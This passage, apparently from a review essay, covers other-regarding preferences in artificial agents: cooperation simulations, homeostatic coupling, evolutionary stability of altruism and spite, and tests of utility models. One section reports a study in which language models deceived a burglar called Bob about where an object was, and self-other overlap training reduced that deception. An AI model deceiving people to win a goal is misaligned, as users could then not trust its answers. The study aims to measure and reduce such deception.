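The elementary calculation can go further. The simulated agents choose with some randomness, cooperating with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4 · advantage)). If two such agents have the same λ and each correctly expects the other's rate of cooperation, we can solve for that rate and square it to get the rate of mutual cooperation. The table compares this with the simulation:

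| λ | Calculated | Simulated, inferring the partner's habits | Simulated, fixed model of the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 55% | 53% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 99% | 100% |

For agents that infer their partner's habits, a few lines of algebra give nearly the same results as the simulation. The simulation adds the last column, which shows the effect of a poor model of the partner. When λ is 0.3 or 0.4, a poor model can prevent much of the cooperation that would otherwise occur. When λ is 0.5 or more, how well agents predict their partner hardly matters.

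The formula may also explain why two sets of runs in the paper gave different results. In both sets, the partner had a λ of 0.7 and cooperated almost always, but when the other agent's λ was 0.20, mutual cooperation was 49 per cent in the first set and 2 per cent in the second. The formula gives 50 per cent for an agent that expects defection and 2 per cent for one that expects cooperation, so the two sets may have differed only in what the agents expected. Albarracin and colleagues instead conclude from the first set that the threshold depends on how one varies the two weights.

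A further comparison, with 25 seeds, separated the effect of predicting a partner from the effect of valuing it. Two selfish agents never cooperated, whether or not they could infer their partner's habits. Two agents that could infer these habits and had a λ of 0.6 cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. The formula also explains why the selfish agents never cooperated, because at λ = 0 the advantage of cooperating is −1 − p, which is negative whatever the agent predicts.

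That result holds for agents that look one move ahead. Prediction can lead a selfish agent to cooperate if the agent also considers how its partner will respond later, as the work on opponent shaping showed. Albarracin and colleagues found a related effect. When agents with λ = 0.3 played against tit-for-tat, looking two moves ahead instead of one raised their cooperation from 47 to 95 per cent. Against another agent of the same kind, whose moves hardly depended on theirs, looking further ahead slightly reduced cooperation.

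When an agent with λ = 0.6 played one with λ = 0, the first cooperated and the second defected, which produced a payoff gap of 5 points per round. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, the caring agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating. Cooperation is the dominant strategy above λ = 0.4, so the agent's predictions about its partner cannot change its choice.

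### Coupling the agents' internal states

Some researchers build concern for others into an agent's regulation of its own body. In *homeostasis*, a living thing keeps internal quantities such as energy or temperature within a healthy range. A homeostatic learning agent has a *drive*, written D, that grows as its internal state moves away from a target, and its reward is the decrease in D.

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, based their simplest test on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and the other has none. Each has high or low energy, and high energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step. At each step the first agent either eats, which sets its own energy to high, or passes food, which does the same for its partner. An agent that only regulated itself almost never passed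 food, and letting it observe its partner's energy changed nothing. It began to share when its drive became:

D = own drive + 0.5 · partner's drive

An agent with this drive that could see its partner's energy passed food mainly when the partner needed it. Without that information, the agent passed food often and indiscriminately.

In their follow-up paper, low energy adds about 2.9 to an agent's drive. If an agent with high energy passes food to a partner with low energy, it has a 10 per cent risk of dropping to low energy itself, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. With a coupling weight of 0.5, passing food also lowers the agent's drive by about 1.5. Over one step, any weight above 0.1 would make sharing worthwhile. Without coupling, passing food can only raise the agent's drive. The coupled drive has the same form as own payoff + w · other's payoff, so the experiment confirms that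 an agent with this preference can learn the behaviour it implies.

The follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), also tested agents that could not directly observe their partner's internal state. Each agent displayed an "expression", five numbers that a fixed network produced from its energy level. The agent with the food learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same decoding to its partner's expression. On a small grid where this agent had to carry food to its partner, both survived for about 350 steps when it only observed the partner's state or expression. When its drive also included the partner's decoded energy, they survived for 2,100 to 2,800 steps. This works because both agents produce expressions in exactly the same way, much as the agents in Cleanup could judge one another because they all valued apples.

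*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) found the same pattern in an agent whose planner considers only its own predicted internal state. Switching off the coupling or connecting the agent to the wrong partner's signals stopped it from helping. When the agents used up energy faster, coupling no longer guaranteed that the partner would be rescued.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes an apparent exception, an agent that tries to keep as many actions and states available as possible. Once its representation included the states of a simulated pet, it gave up some of its own freedom to let the pet move around more. The agent had no explicit goal of helping, but it sought variety in all the states it represented, so adding the pet's states to its representation also added them to its objective.

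### Training representations instead of rewards

Designers can also try to change how a network represents other agents without changing its reward. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) takes this idea from research on empathy. Some theories of empathy hold that the brain represents one's own experiences and other people's in partly the same way.

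Researchers gave a language model pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one, the model plans to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob plans the theft and the model has to suggest a room to him. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the *activations* at one layer, which are the numbers the network computes there as it processes text. They then trained the model to reduce the average squared difference between the two sets of activations.

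In the test, the model and Bob both want an expensive object, and Bob asks the model which room it is in. Pointing Bob to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The training reduced deceptive answers from 74 to 17 per cent in a model with 7 billion parameters, from 100 to 9 per cent in one with 27 billion, and from 100 to 3 per cent in one with 78 billion. Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The trained models could still tell Bob's beliefs from their own with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy, so the training hadn't simply merged the two.

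It is less clear how far the effect carries over to new situations. In a treasure hunt not used in training, the two larger models stopped deceiving, but the smallest still deceived in almost every case. The drop in deception is also less closely tied to overlap than one would expect from the method's name. In the 27-billion-parameter model, deception fell sharply, but Carauleanu and colleagues found more overlap in only one of the two main types of layer, while the average across the other did not change.

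Honesty towards Bob is also weak evidence of concern for him. The model loses the prize it was told to want by answering truthfully, but a model that has learned to answer Bob's question as it would answer its own would give the same reply without caring what happens to Bob. These models are also small and old by current standards.

### Where trained concern breaks down

Unequal concern is the most obvious danger. In Albarracin and colleagues' simulations, the agent that cared less always earned more, and the payoff gap grew with the difference between the two agents' λ values. They suggest, but haven't tested, letting an agent adjust its λ to the one it infers in its partner, which would resemble Levine's model. Even equal concern can leave the work unevenly divided. In Mohamed and colleagues' Cleanup experiment, all five benevolent agents put the same weight on the others' true rewards,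 yet the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning.

An agent that relies on what others report about their rewards also gives them a reason to lie. Suppose Row has a λ of 0.15 and, when Column reports its payoffs truthfully, defects whatever Column does. If Column doubles all the payoffs it reports, Row believes that cooperating with a defector would bring Column 8 extra points instead of 4. Row values those 8 points at 1.2 and the point it gives up at only 0.85, so it cooperates, and Column defects and gets 5 instead of 1. Against a partner that dislikes being ahead, Column would do better to underreport its payoffs and appear poor.

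Mohamed and colleagues point out that self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to each other. Estimating rewards from observed events removes the need for such reports, though an agent might then hide what it does. The partners in Yoshida and Man's experiments couldn't fake distress, because a fixed network produced their expressions.

Cooperation may also depend on the particular agents that trained together. Wei et al. and Mohamed et al. measured agents only alongside their training partners. Repeating the training with new random seeds shows that the method works reliably, but it does not test agents with unfamiliar partners, because each new group still learns and plays together. Albarracin et al. paired an agent with several unfamiliar fixed strategies. It cooperated in at least 97 per cent of rounds with each of them, but both sides did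 well only when the partner played tit-for-tat.

Agents that have learned to divide the work could do especially badly with new partners. In Cleanup, if two agents that had each learned to eat apples while a partner cleaned the river were paired, neither would clean and the apples would stop growing. Agents from pairs in which both clean should cope better with a new partner. Researchers could test this by pairing agents from separate training runs.

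## Checking whether concern survives exploitation and selection

In Albarracin and colleagues' simulations, the agent that cared less always earned more. If people keep the agents that earn the most and discard the rest, concern could disappear even from a population that started with plenty of it. Economists have studied this problem for decades in settings where biological or cultural evolution does the selecting.

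### Preferences choose and payoffs select

In the *indirect evolutionary approach*, which Werner Güth and Menachem Yaari pioneered in 1992, agents inherit preferences instead of the actions they inherit in ordinary evolutionary game theory. Each agent chooses the action it most prefers, and the material payoff from that action determines how far its preference spreads. A preference is *evolutionarily stable* if, once almost everyone has it, agents with it earn more than agents with any rare new preference. Agents that care about others therefore last only if they earn enough material payoff themselves, even though their own payoff is not all they want.

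In the Prisoner's Dilemma, plain altruists do badly. Suppose a share p of the population has λ = 0.5 and always cooperates, while the rest are egoists and always defect. An altruist averages 3p points and an egoist 1 + 4p, so egoists score higher for every value of p. Making preferences visible doesn't change this, because neither type adjusts to its partner.

The result changes if altruists care only about other altruists, a simple version of the type-dependent concern in Levine's model. When types are visible, altruists cooperate with each other and defect against egoists. Altruists then average 1 + 2p while egoists average 1, so altruists spread. When types are hidden, altruists have to treat everyone alike. If they cooperate, they again average 3p, which is less than egoists get.

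Even unconditional altruism can pay in games where a partner's best choice depends on what it expects. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, uses a game in which two agents each choose how much effort to make. An agent that chooses x while its partner chooses y gets:

x · (10 + k·y − x)

If k is one half, each agent's effort makes the other's more productive. Suppose altruists give their partner's payoff a weight of 1/3, relative to a weight of 1 on their own, and everyone can see who is an altruist. The equilibria are:

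| Pair | Efforts | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two egoists | 6.67 each | 44.4 each |
| An altruist and an egoist | 7.27 and 6.82 | 44.6 and 46.5 |
| Two altruists | 7.5 each | 46.9 each |

The altruist earns less than its egoist partner, but altruists spread if they earn more than egoists would with the same kind of partner. With an egoist partner, an altruist gets 44.6 and an egoist gets 44.4. With an altruist partner, an altruist gets 46.9 and an egoist gets 46.5. Altruists therefore spread from any starting share of the population. They earn more because an egoist that recognizes its partner as an altruist expects more effort from it, and so works harder itself.

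If preferences are hidden, this advantage disappears. A lone altruist among egoists works harder than they do, but its partners don't know this and keep their effort at 6.67, so it gets only 44.1. A lone egoist among altruists gets 47.3, more than the altruists' 46.9, so egoists spread.

### Visible preferences can favour spite too

Bester and Güth showed in 1998 that altruism can be stable in this effort game. Possajennikov extended the result two years later, as DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton recount in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. When preferences are visible, the stable weight on the other's payoff is k/(2 − k). This weight is 1/3 when k = 1/2, but −1/5 when k = −1/2, so selection favours spite in the second case.

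k is negative when agents get in each other's way, as when people fish in the same lake. In Alger's example, two egoists get 16 each. An agent with a weight of −1/2 fishes more, and an egoist that sees this cuts back because there will be fewer fish to catch. The spiteful agent gets about 16.02, just enough for its type to spread while rare. Once selection has brought everyone to the stable weight of −1/5, each gets only 15.6, less than in a population of egoists.

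Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002) proved a much more general result in *What to Maximize If You Must*. In almost every game with smoothly varying choices, and for almost every way of distorting an agent's goals, some degree of the distortion raises the agent's material payoff if others can see it. The distortion could be altruism, spite, overconfidence or a concern for status. A small distortion moves the agent only slightly away from its best choice, which reduces its payoff very little because the payoff is nearly flat around its maximum. The partner's reaction usually has a larger effect on the agent's payoff.

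The theorem implies that pure payoff maximisers won't take over the population, but it doesn't establish what will. It also doesn't cover the two-action Prisoner's Dilemma, where a λ of 0.1 changes nobody's choice.

### When nobody can see what an agent values

When agents cannot observe each other's preferences, selection generally leads back to material self-interest. Ely and Yilankaya showed in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* that the population's overall play must then be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that everyone defects. All agents face the same mix of partners, and none can influence that mix by being known to care about others. An egoist picks the action that earns the most against this mix, so agents with other preferences cannot earn more.

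Weak concern for others can survive this selection. An agent with λ = 0.1 defects just as an egoist does, so it gets the same payoff and survives. Selection removes only concern that changes behaviour, so a population could keep traces of concern that have never lowered an agent's payoff but might matter in a different game.

Real agents often have only partial evidence about each other's preferences. Heifetz and colleagues gave an example where agents see each other's preferences only in some encounters, or only through noise, and departures from self-interest still survive. The reliability of the evidence can matter more than its frequency. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found that signals that fully reveal a partner's preferences can destabilise an equilibrium such as mutual defection even if they are very rare. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) showed that signals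 that reveal almost nothing can't do so, however frequent they are. Occasional reliable inspections therefore look more promising than frequent weak signals for moving a population out of mutual defection.

### When like meets like

In the models so far, agents meet at random. But people often deal with relatives and with others who share their town, religion or values. Alger and Weibull measure this tendency with an *index of assortativity*. For a rare type, the index is the chance that an agent of that type has a partner of the same type. It is 0 when agents meet at random and 1 when they meet only their own type. When full siblings interact, it is one half for a trait they inherit from their parents.

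They proved that when preferences are hidden, selection favours Kantian agents whose degree of morality κ, the weight on what they would get if the other made the same choice, equals this index. To see why, suppose that everyone chooses x and a rare newcomer chooses y. With an index of σ, the newcomer's average payoff is:

(1 − σ) · π(y, x) + σ · π(y, y)

This is the utility function of a Kantian with κ = σ. If the residents are such Kantians, they have chosen the x that maximises it, so no newcomer can do better by choosing something else.

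In the Prisoner's Dilemma with an index of assortment of one half, Kantians with κ = ½ who can randomise cooperate two thirds of the time and average 2.56 points. A rare agent that always defects averages 2.33, and one that always cooperates averages 2.5, so neither can invade. A population of egoists is easy to invade, because egoists get 1 point each while a rare cooperator meets another cooperator half the time and averages 1.5. The advantage of concern shrinks as the index falls, and at 1/4 or below the stable population always defects.

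*Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions* (Alger and Lehmann, 2023) found that if agents can also see each other's types and adjust to them, they become fully Kantian towards their own type. They treat other types with the degree of morality that would be stable if everyone met at random.

Letting agents choose their partners does not necessarily protect concern, even though caring agents could then pair up with each other. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) shows that selfish preferences and preferences for the highest total payoff can each fail. The second kind can fail in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the temptation payoff is 7 instead of 5. An agent that cares only about the total can produce 7 by cooperating with a defecting egoist, and it can produce no more with another agent like itself. It therefore has no reason to leave the egoist,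 who keeps all 7 points.

### Secret handshakes and their mimics

Agents that recognise each other may be able to invade a population of defectors. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, imagined mutants that use a *secret handshake*: they carry a signal, cooperate with anyone who shows it and defect against everyone else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mutant gets 1 against an ordinary defector, as defectors do against each other, and 3 against another mutant. The mutants therefore earn more than the defectors and spread.

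The mutants can then be exploited themselves. A mimic that gives the handshake and defects gets a payoff of 5 from every mutant it meets, so mimics spread and cooperation collapses. Robson concluded that the handshake can bring cooperation to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma only for a time. In a coordination game such as Hi-Lo, mutants that play Hi with each other can take over a population stuck on Lo, and the improvement lasts because a mimic that played Lo against them would get nothing.

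After cooperation collapses, a new group can restart it with a different signal. *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) studies this cycle with signals that reduce the sender's payoff. As mutations become extremely rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average. In simulations with more frequent mutations, it can last for long periods. Raising the gain from mutual cooperation or lowering the gain from exploiting a cooperator generally increases cooperation, although in some cases raising the gain from exploitation also increased it.

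A handshake fails because a program can send the signal and then defect. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves avoid this weakness, because a program that defects on its partner is no longer a copy.

### Fixed habits and the cost of thinking

The results on visible preferences assume that each agent works out its best response to its partner's preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore added agents that ignore their partner's preferences and always take the same action.

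In the effort game with k = ½, a population of visible altruists with the stable weight of 1/3 can't drive out a newcomer that always makes an effort of 7.5. An altruist's best response to 7.5 is also 7.5, so the newcomer gets 46.9, the same as the altruists. Similarly, a population that always makes the selfish effort of 6.67 can't drive out egoists that calculate their best response, because they also choose 6.67. No newcomer can do better than the members of either population, but some can do equally well and remain, so concern is one of several possible outcomes.

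DiGiovanni and colleagues next penalized agents for the complexity of their strategies. In a single game, even a tiny penalty for working out a best response eliminates concern for others. Agents with a fixed effort of 7.5 get slightly higher payoffs than the altruists and replace them. Agents that make less effort can then invade this population, and the only stable outcome is for everyone to make a fixed effort of 6.67, the selfish level.

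Playing several games can reverse this. An agent that relies on habit must store a separate action for each game, while an altruist can use the same weight on the other player's payoff in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents playing two versions of the effort game, with a penalty for each number an agent stored. A penalty of 0.0015, less than 1 per cent of what agents earned in either game, was enough for every population to settle on agents that work out their best responses and give some weight to the other player's payoff.

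That weight could be positive or negative. When games with k = ½ and k = −½ were equally common, mild altruism evolved. When 90 per cent of the games had k = −½, the agents became spiteful and their total payoff was close to the lowest in the experiment. In another set of runs, one game had strong negative effects between agents and the other had weak positive ones. Spite evolved even when agents played the first game only a small fraction of the time. An average over the games agents face can therefore be a poor predictor of what they will come to value.

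The penalty for each stored number was 150 times the penalty for working out best responses. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this may look unrealistic, but argue that an agent learns to optimise once, while it has to learn and recognise a new habit for every situation. This is plausible, but they did not measure how demanding either task is, and the result depends on how the two compare.

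Complexity penalties also make it harder for secret handshakes to spread. An agent that recognises a signal and treats two groups differently needs a more complicated strategy than one that always takes the same action. In a single game, the penalty for this added complexity is enough to keep a few handshakers from invading a population that plays the selfish equilibrium. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect the same result across several games but have not proved it.

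### Selection by developers and markets

Developers copy and modify AI systems that perform well, and customers abandon those that don't. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that agents trained together by reinforcement learning may acquire concern or spite much as their simulated populations did, because training strengthens whatever earns reward and often penalises complexity. They did not test this conjecture by training such agents.

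The points an agent earns in a game need not decide whether people keep it. Wang and Szolnoki (2024), in *Competition between self- and other-regarding preferences in resolving social dilemmas*, simulated agents on a grid that contributed to shared pots and copied their neighbours. Self-regarding agents tended to copy neighbours with high payoffs, while other-regarding agents tended to copy those whose own neighbours did well. Other-regarding cooperators could displace self-regarding ones even when their contributions were somewhat less productive. They rarely turned into defectors, because defection didn't meet their standard of success. In the indirect evolutionary approach, concern survives only if it earns its holders high enough payoffs, but in this model it also affected which neighbours agents copied.

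How an AI system's success is measured depends on who owns the agents. A company that runs both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 6 points from two cooperators and 2 from two defectors, so it benefits from keeping agents that care about each other. A customer who buys one agent to bargain with strangers gets only that agent's points and will replace an altruist that repeatedly scores zero. Competition is therefore most likely to remove concern where agents act for rival owners, which is also where outsiders would most want agents to have it.

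Matching and visibility also differ between AI systems and animals. Copies of one model often work together, which raises the index of assortativity, and at an index of 2/3 or more the stable Kantian always cooperates. Developers can also let others inspect a system, which has no counterpart in animal evolution. But a developer that notices rivals' agents cooperating on some signal can build a mimic at once, without waiting for a mutation, so the cooperative phase of the handshake cycle could be short.

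### When concern itself does harm

Caring about others can make agents do badly even if they never meet an egoist. Suppose two delivery vehicles can each cross a river by either of two bridges, and each vehicle's near bridge is the other's far one. Crossing takes 1 minute if a vehicle has the bridge to itself and 2 minutes if both use it. Going to the far bridge adds 1.5 minutes.

Two selfish vehicles always use their near bridges, for a total of 2 minutes. If both instead start on their far bridges, perhaps because each expects the other to be on its near one, each takes 2.5 minutes, for a total of 5. A vehicle that switches alone saves itself half a minute but delays the other by a full minute. An egoist switches anyway, and the other then does too. With a λ above 1/3, each vehicle stays put to avoid delaying the other, so both keep making the detour unless they agree to switch together.

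Games like this, where agents slow each other down by using the same resources, are *congestion games*. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues studied them in 2010, with delays that grow linearly with traffic. If agents are selfish, the total delay in the worst equilibrium can be up to 2.5 times the lowest possible total. If each agent gives everyone's delay the same weight as its own, it can be up to 3 times the lowest total. Equal weights do guarantee that the best arrangement is an equilibrium, but much worse arrangements can be equilibria too.

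Concern can also make help too easy to get. James Buchanan described this in 1975 as the *Samaritan's dilemma*. Suppose Row has 10 points and dislikes being ahead so much that it always shares until both have the same. Column starts with none but can earn 4 points by doing work that it would give up 3 points to avoid. Without help, Column would work. With Row's help, both end up with 7 points if Column works and 5 if it doesn't. After the effort, the 7 points are worth only 4 to Column, so it does nothing and Row gets 5 points instead of 7. Row would like to threaten to withhold its help, but Column wouldn't believe the threat, because Row prefers to share even after Column has chosen not to work.

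Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark made a related argument in 1988 about threats within families. An altruist may be unwilling to punish, so others have less reason to behave well. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a little concern helps. With λ = 0.1, GRIM players can sustain cooperation when the chance of another round is about 0.43, rather than 0.5, because exploiting a partner is less attractive. But when λ is between 0.2 and 0.4, GRIM's threat to defect forever is not credible.

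A designer can fix this case by changing the punishment so that, after a defection, the offender has to cooperate in every later round while the victim defects. At λ = 0.3, both players are willing to do this, because the offender gets a utility of 1.5 by cooperating with a defector and 1 by defecting, while the victim gets 3.5 by exploiting the offender and 3 by cooperating. Since each player gets 3 a round from mutual cooperation, the threat deters defection whenever the chance of another round is at least one quarter.

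## Testing whether the model says more than an ordinary utility function

A model of concern can produce cooperation, and even survive selection, without predicting anything that an ordinary utility function would not. A reviewer can test for this by checking five things in turn: whether fixed utilities can replace the model, whether it predicts different choices when the payoffs stay the same, what behaviour it rules out, whether its parameters carry over to new games, and whether an observer could recognise the concern it describes from choices alone.

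### Replacing the model with fixed utilities

The reviewer starts by looking for a fixed utility function over the players' payoffs that leads to the same choices as the model in every game. If there is one, the model fails this test, because concern adds nothing to its predictions. The weighted average and inequity aversion both fail because they are such functions. A model in which two agents put fixed weights on each other's utility also fails, because their choices match those of agents with fixed weights on payoffs.

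A model that fails this test can still be useful, because a function of payoffs can distinguish between motives. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, Row cooperated either because it had a concern weight of one half or because it disliked defecting enough to give up 2.5 points to avoid it. One more game is enough to tell these motives apart. Suppose that cooperating with a cooperator still lowers Row's payoff by 2 points but raises Column's by only 1 point instead of 3. If Row has the concern weight, it compares half of Column's 1-point gain with half of its own 2-point loss and defects. If Row dislikes defecting, it still cooperates, because it loses only 2 points, less than the 2.5 it would give up.

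Rabin's model of intentions passes this test because its players' utility depends on their beliefs as well as their payoffs. Levine's model passes when Row's partner changes, because Row then values the same payoffs differently. A modeller can make such models fail by describing outcomes in enough detail for an ordinary utility function to replace them, so the useful result is the shortest description that allows this. When a replacement succeeds, the reviewer should also note what it leaves out. For interdependent utilities, it leaves out any reason Row has to prefer partners that care about Row.

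### Keeping the payoffs and changing something else

In the next test, the reviewer holds the payoffs constant and changes the options a player turned down, who made the choice, or who the partner is. A utility function that depends only on payoffs predicts that behavior will stay the same. But people do respond to such changes. For example, responders judged the same low offer differently depending on what else the proposer could have offered. Levine's and Rabin's models both predict some change of this kind, so both pass the test.

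A model can pass this test and still miss something important. *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) reports experiments in which people who could share money with a stranger gave away about 23 per cent when giving a dollar cost a dollar. The paper also cites two studies that used "double-blind" procedures to give people more anonymity, and average giving in those studies was only 9 and 15 per cent. The recipient's character and intentions can't explain this difference, because the recipient was a passive stranger in every case. A wish to look generous could explain it, although the studies may have differed in other ways too.

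To pass this test, a model must also specify in advance which changes matter. Andreoni and Miller suggest letting preferences depend on attributes of the game, such as its rules, the level of anonymity, the sex of the other player and the wording of the instructions. They leave open how each attribute changes preferences. Until someone specifies this, a modeller could use the attributes to explain any result afterwards.

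### Counting what the model rules out

Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991 that a model's restrictiveness could be measured by the share of possible data sets that it explains exactly. This is easy to calculate for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Row's behaviour comes down to what it does against a cooperator and what it does against a defector, so there are four possible patterns. If Row also plays a second game, in which the temptation payoff is 7 instead of 5, there are sixteen. Ignoring ties, the models can produce this many:

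| Model | One game (of 4) | Two games, same parameters (of 16) | Two games, new parameters for each (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight on the other's payoff | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Separate weights when ahead and behind | 4 | 9 | 16 |

With separate weights, as in Charness and Rabin's function, the model can fit anything Row does in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. If the modeller may also choose new weights for each game, the model can fit anything Row does in two games. Keeping the same weights for both games rules out seven of the sixteen patterns. A reviewer should therefore ask how many games the modeller fitted with one set of parameters before judging how well the model fits.

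When people can choose from a continuous range, the reviewer can look for contradictions between choices instead of counting patterns. Andreoni and Miller had 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner in eight or eleven problems. Each token was worth between 1 and 4 points, often a different amount for the student than for the partner. In one problem, each of 60 tokens was worth 1 point if kept and 2 if passed on, so the student gave up half a point for each point the partner received. In another, the values were reversed, so the student gave up 2 points for each point the partner received.

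Suppose a student keeps 50 points and gives 20 when giving a point takes fewer tokens than keeping one, but keeps 20 and gives 50 when giving a point takes more. In both problems, the student could have chosen the other split and had tokens left over. If more points are better, no utility function over the two payoffs could produce both choices. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out contradictions like this one, including those that appear only across a longer chain of choices.

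Only 18 of the 176 students broke GARP or a related axiom. For 14 of them, a tiny change in their choices would have removed the contradiction, and three had serious violations. The test could easily have detected more violations, because when Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random, 78 per cent broke the axioms over eight problems and 95 per cent over eleven.

This result helps the sceptic more than the defender of a special model of concern. An ordinary utility function over two payoffs could have produced almost everyone's choices, and we can't tell which function from consistency alone. About 23 per cent of the students kept everything, 14 per cent always equalised the payoffs, and 6 per cent gave each token to the person it was worth more to, all with perfect consistency. A model of concern therefore has to rule out some consistent behaviour too.

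Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, developed a measure that also works for noisy data and for models too complicated to analyse by hand. The reviewer makes up many random data sets that meet a few basic conditions, such as that people prefer more money to less, and fits the model to each. In its simplest form, the measure is:

restrictiveness = model's average error on made-up data / naive rule's average error on the same data

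The naive rule is a simple prediction that any sensible model should beat. A model that fits everything scores 0, and one that does no better than the naive rule scores 1. A restrictive model is only worth having if it also fits real behaviour, so they pair this with a second measure:

completeness = (naive rule's error − model's error) / (naive rule's error − lowest achievable error)

Suppose the naive rule has an error of 10 on real data, the model has an error of 4, and the best possible prediction has an error of 2. The model removes 6 of the 8 points of error that could be removed, so its completeness is 6/8, or 75 per cent.

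Restrictiveness and completeness can differ sharply. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) applied both measures to the guaranteed amounts that 179 people considered as good as various lotteries. It tested *prospect theory*, in which people distort both the value of prizes and their probabilities. A version with three adjustable parameters had a restrictiveness of 0.123. Fixing one parameter raised this to 0.584 and barely changed completeness, so the extra parameter had mostly helped the theory fit behaviour that people don't show.

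They found a similar gap between two ways of using one language model. Restrictiveness was 0.328 when the model wrote a prediction program without running any code, but 0.025 when it could run code and revise its work. Completeness was about 0.99 both times, so we can infer little about how much a prediction method assumes from how closely it fits people's choices.

Counting parameters is no substitute for measuring restrictiveness. In the 2020 study, two models of how people first play an unfamiliar game had the same number of parameters but differed substantially in restrictiveness, and the more restrictive one also fitted real play better. These applications don't cover concern for others, but a reviewer could use the same procedure on made-up patterns of giving. The result would depend on which patterns the reviewer considered possible, so trying several sets of conditions for what counts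 as possible would be wise.

### Carrying parameters to a new game

A model that fits people's behavior in one game may describe a lasting feature of those people or only the details of that game. To tell which, the reviewer fits the parameters in one game and then uses them, without changing them, to predict behavior in another.

Andreoni and Miller tried this with their data on giving. They sorted the students by whether their choices came closest to keeping everything (47 per cent), equalising payoffs (30 per cent) or maximising the total (22 per cent). For students who fitted none of these exactly, they estimated the same type of formula that Wei and colleagues later used to train agents in Cleanup. They then predicted the cooperation rate in an earlier experiment, in which people played 200 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with changing partners. They predicted between 6 and 22 per cent,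 and the actual average was 20 per cent.

For the payoffs used here, the same estimates imply that the 22 per cent who favour the total always cooperate and the 47 per cent who lean towards selfishness always defect. The remaining 30 per cent cooperate if they expect at least a quarter of partners to do so, assuming they maximise their average utility. Cooperation can therefore settle at about 53 per cent if this group expects enough partners to cooperate, or 22 per cent if it does not. The higher figure is close to the rate of about one half in one-shot experiments.

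The parameters Fehr and Schmidt chose for inequity aversion in 1999 do worse here. Under them, too few people are willing to cooperate for anyone to trust a random partner, so nobody cooperates if people's expectations are correct.

Those parameters were the subject of a long and bitter dispute. Fehr and Schmidt had used ultimatum games to choose a distribution of α, the dislike of being behind, and β, the dislike of being ahead:

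| Share of people | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 |

Fehr and Schmidt then compared the model's predictions with results from four other games. Shaked (2005), in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, objected that ultimatum games can't determine α and β. A proposer who offers half reveals only that β is at least 0.5, and Fehr and Schmidt chose 0.6. The data also don't show how the same person behaved as both proposer and responder, so they can't show which α goes with which β.

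Shaked showed that the choice of 0.6 mattered in a market game. One proposer makes an offer to five responders and splits the money with one of those who accept, picked at random. In experiments the proposer usually kept nearly everything. The model predicts this outcome if at least one responder is selfish and the proposer's β is below 5/6. Above that value, the proposer would rather share. For each point given away, the proposer loses 1 but reduces its lead over the recipient by 2 and over each of the other four responders by 1. The model averages these six points over the five responders, so the reduction is worth 6β/5 to the proposer.

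If 30 per cent of people are selfish, the chance that at least one of five responders is selfish is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent, close to the experiment's figure of about 80 per cent. But if the people with a β of 0.6 had a β of 0.84 instead, which fits the ultimatum offers equally well, 40 per cent of proposers would want to share and the prediction would fall to 50 per cent. Shaked concluded that the choice of parameters had in effect depended partly on the market game's results, so those results couldn't also confirm the parameters.

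In another of the four games, proposers competed with one another, and the responder ended up with almost all the money. The model predicts this result for every value of α and β. Shaked pointed out that any utility function in which a player always prefers the better-paid position predicts it too, so the correct prediction is not evidence for inequity aversion in particular.

Binmore and Shaked (2010) broadened the criticism in *Experimental economics*, using inequity aversion as a case study to argue that the field should tighten its standards. They objected that Fehr and Schmidt had changed the distribution of α and β in three later papers on contracts. Those papers assume that 60 per cent of people are selfish and that the rest have α = 2 and β = 0.6.

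Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed the ultimatum data identified a single distribution, and that they had called their original comparison a crude first test. Shaked had already noted that they later described the same predictions as "quantitatively accurate". Fehr and Schmidt also explained that using four types of people in the contract papers made the mathematics too tedious, and that they had used the simpler distribution unchanged in all three.

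They also defended using an incomplete theory. One contract experiment compared paying a generous wage in advance with promising a voluntary bonus afterwards. Their model predicts that bonuses work better whatever the mix of fair and selfish people, and the bonuses did work better. For the bonus contracts, the model predicted an average effort of 5.4, close to the actual 5.2, but an average bonus of 6.2, well below the 10.4 people paid.

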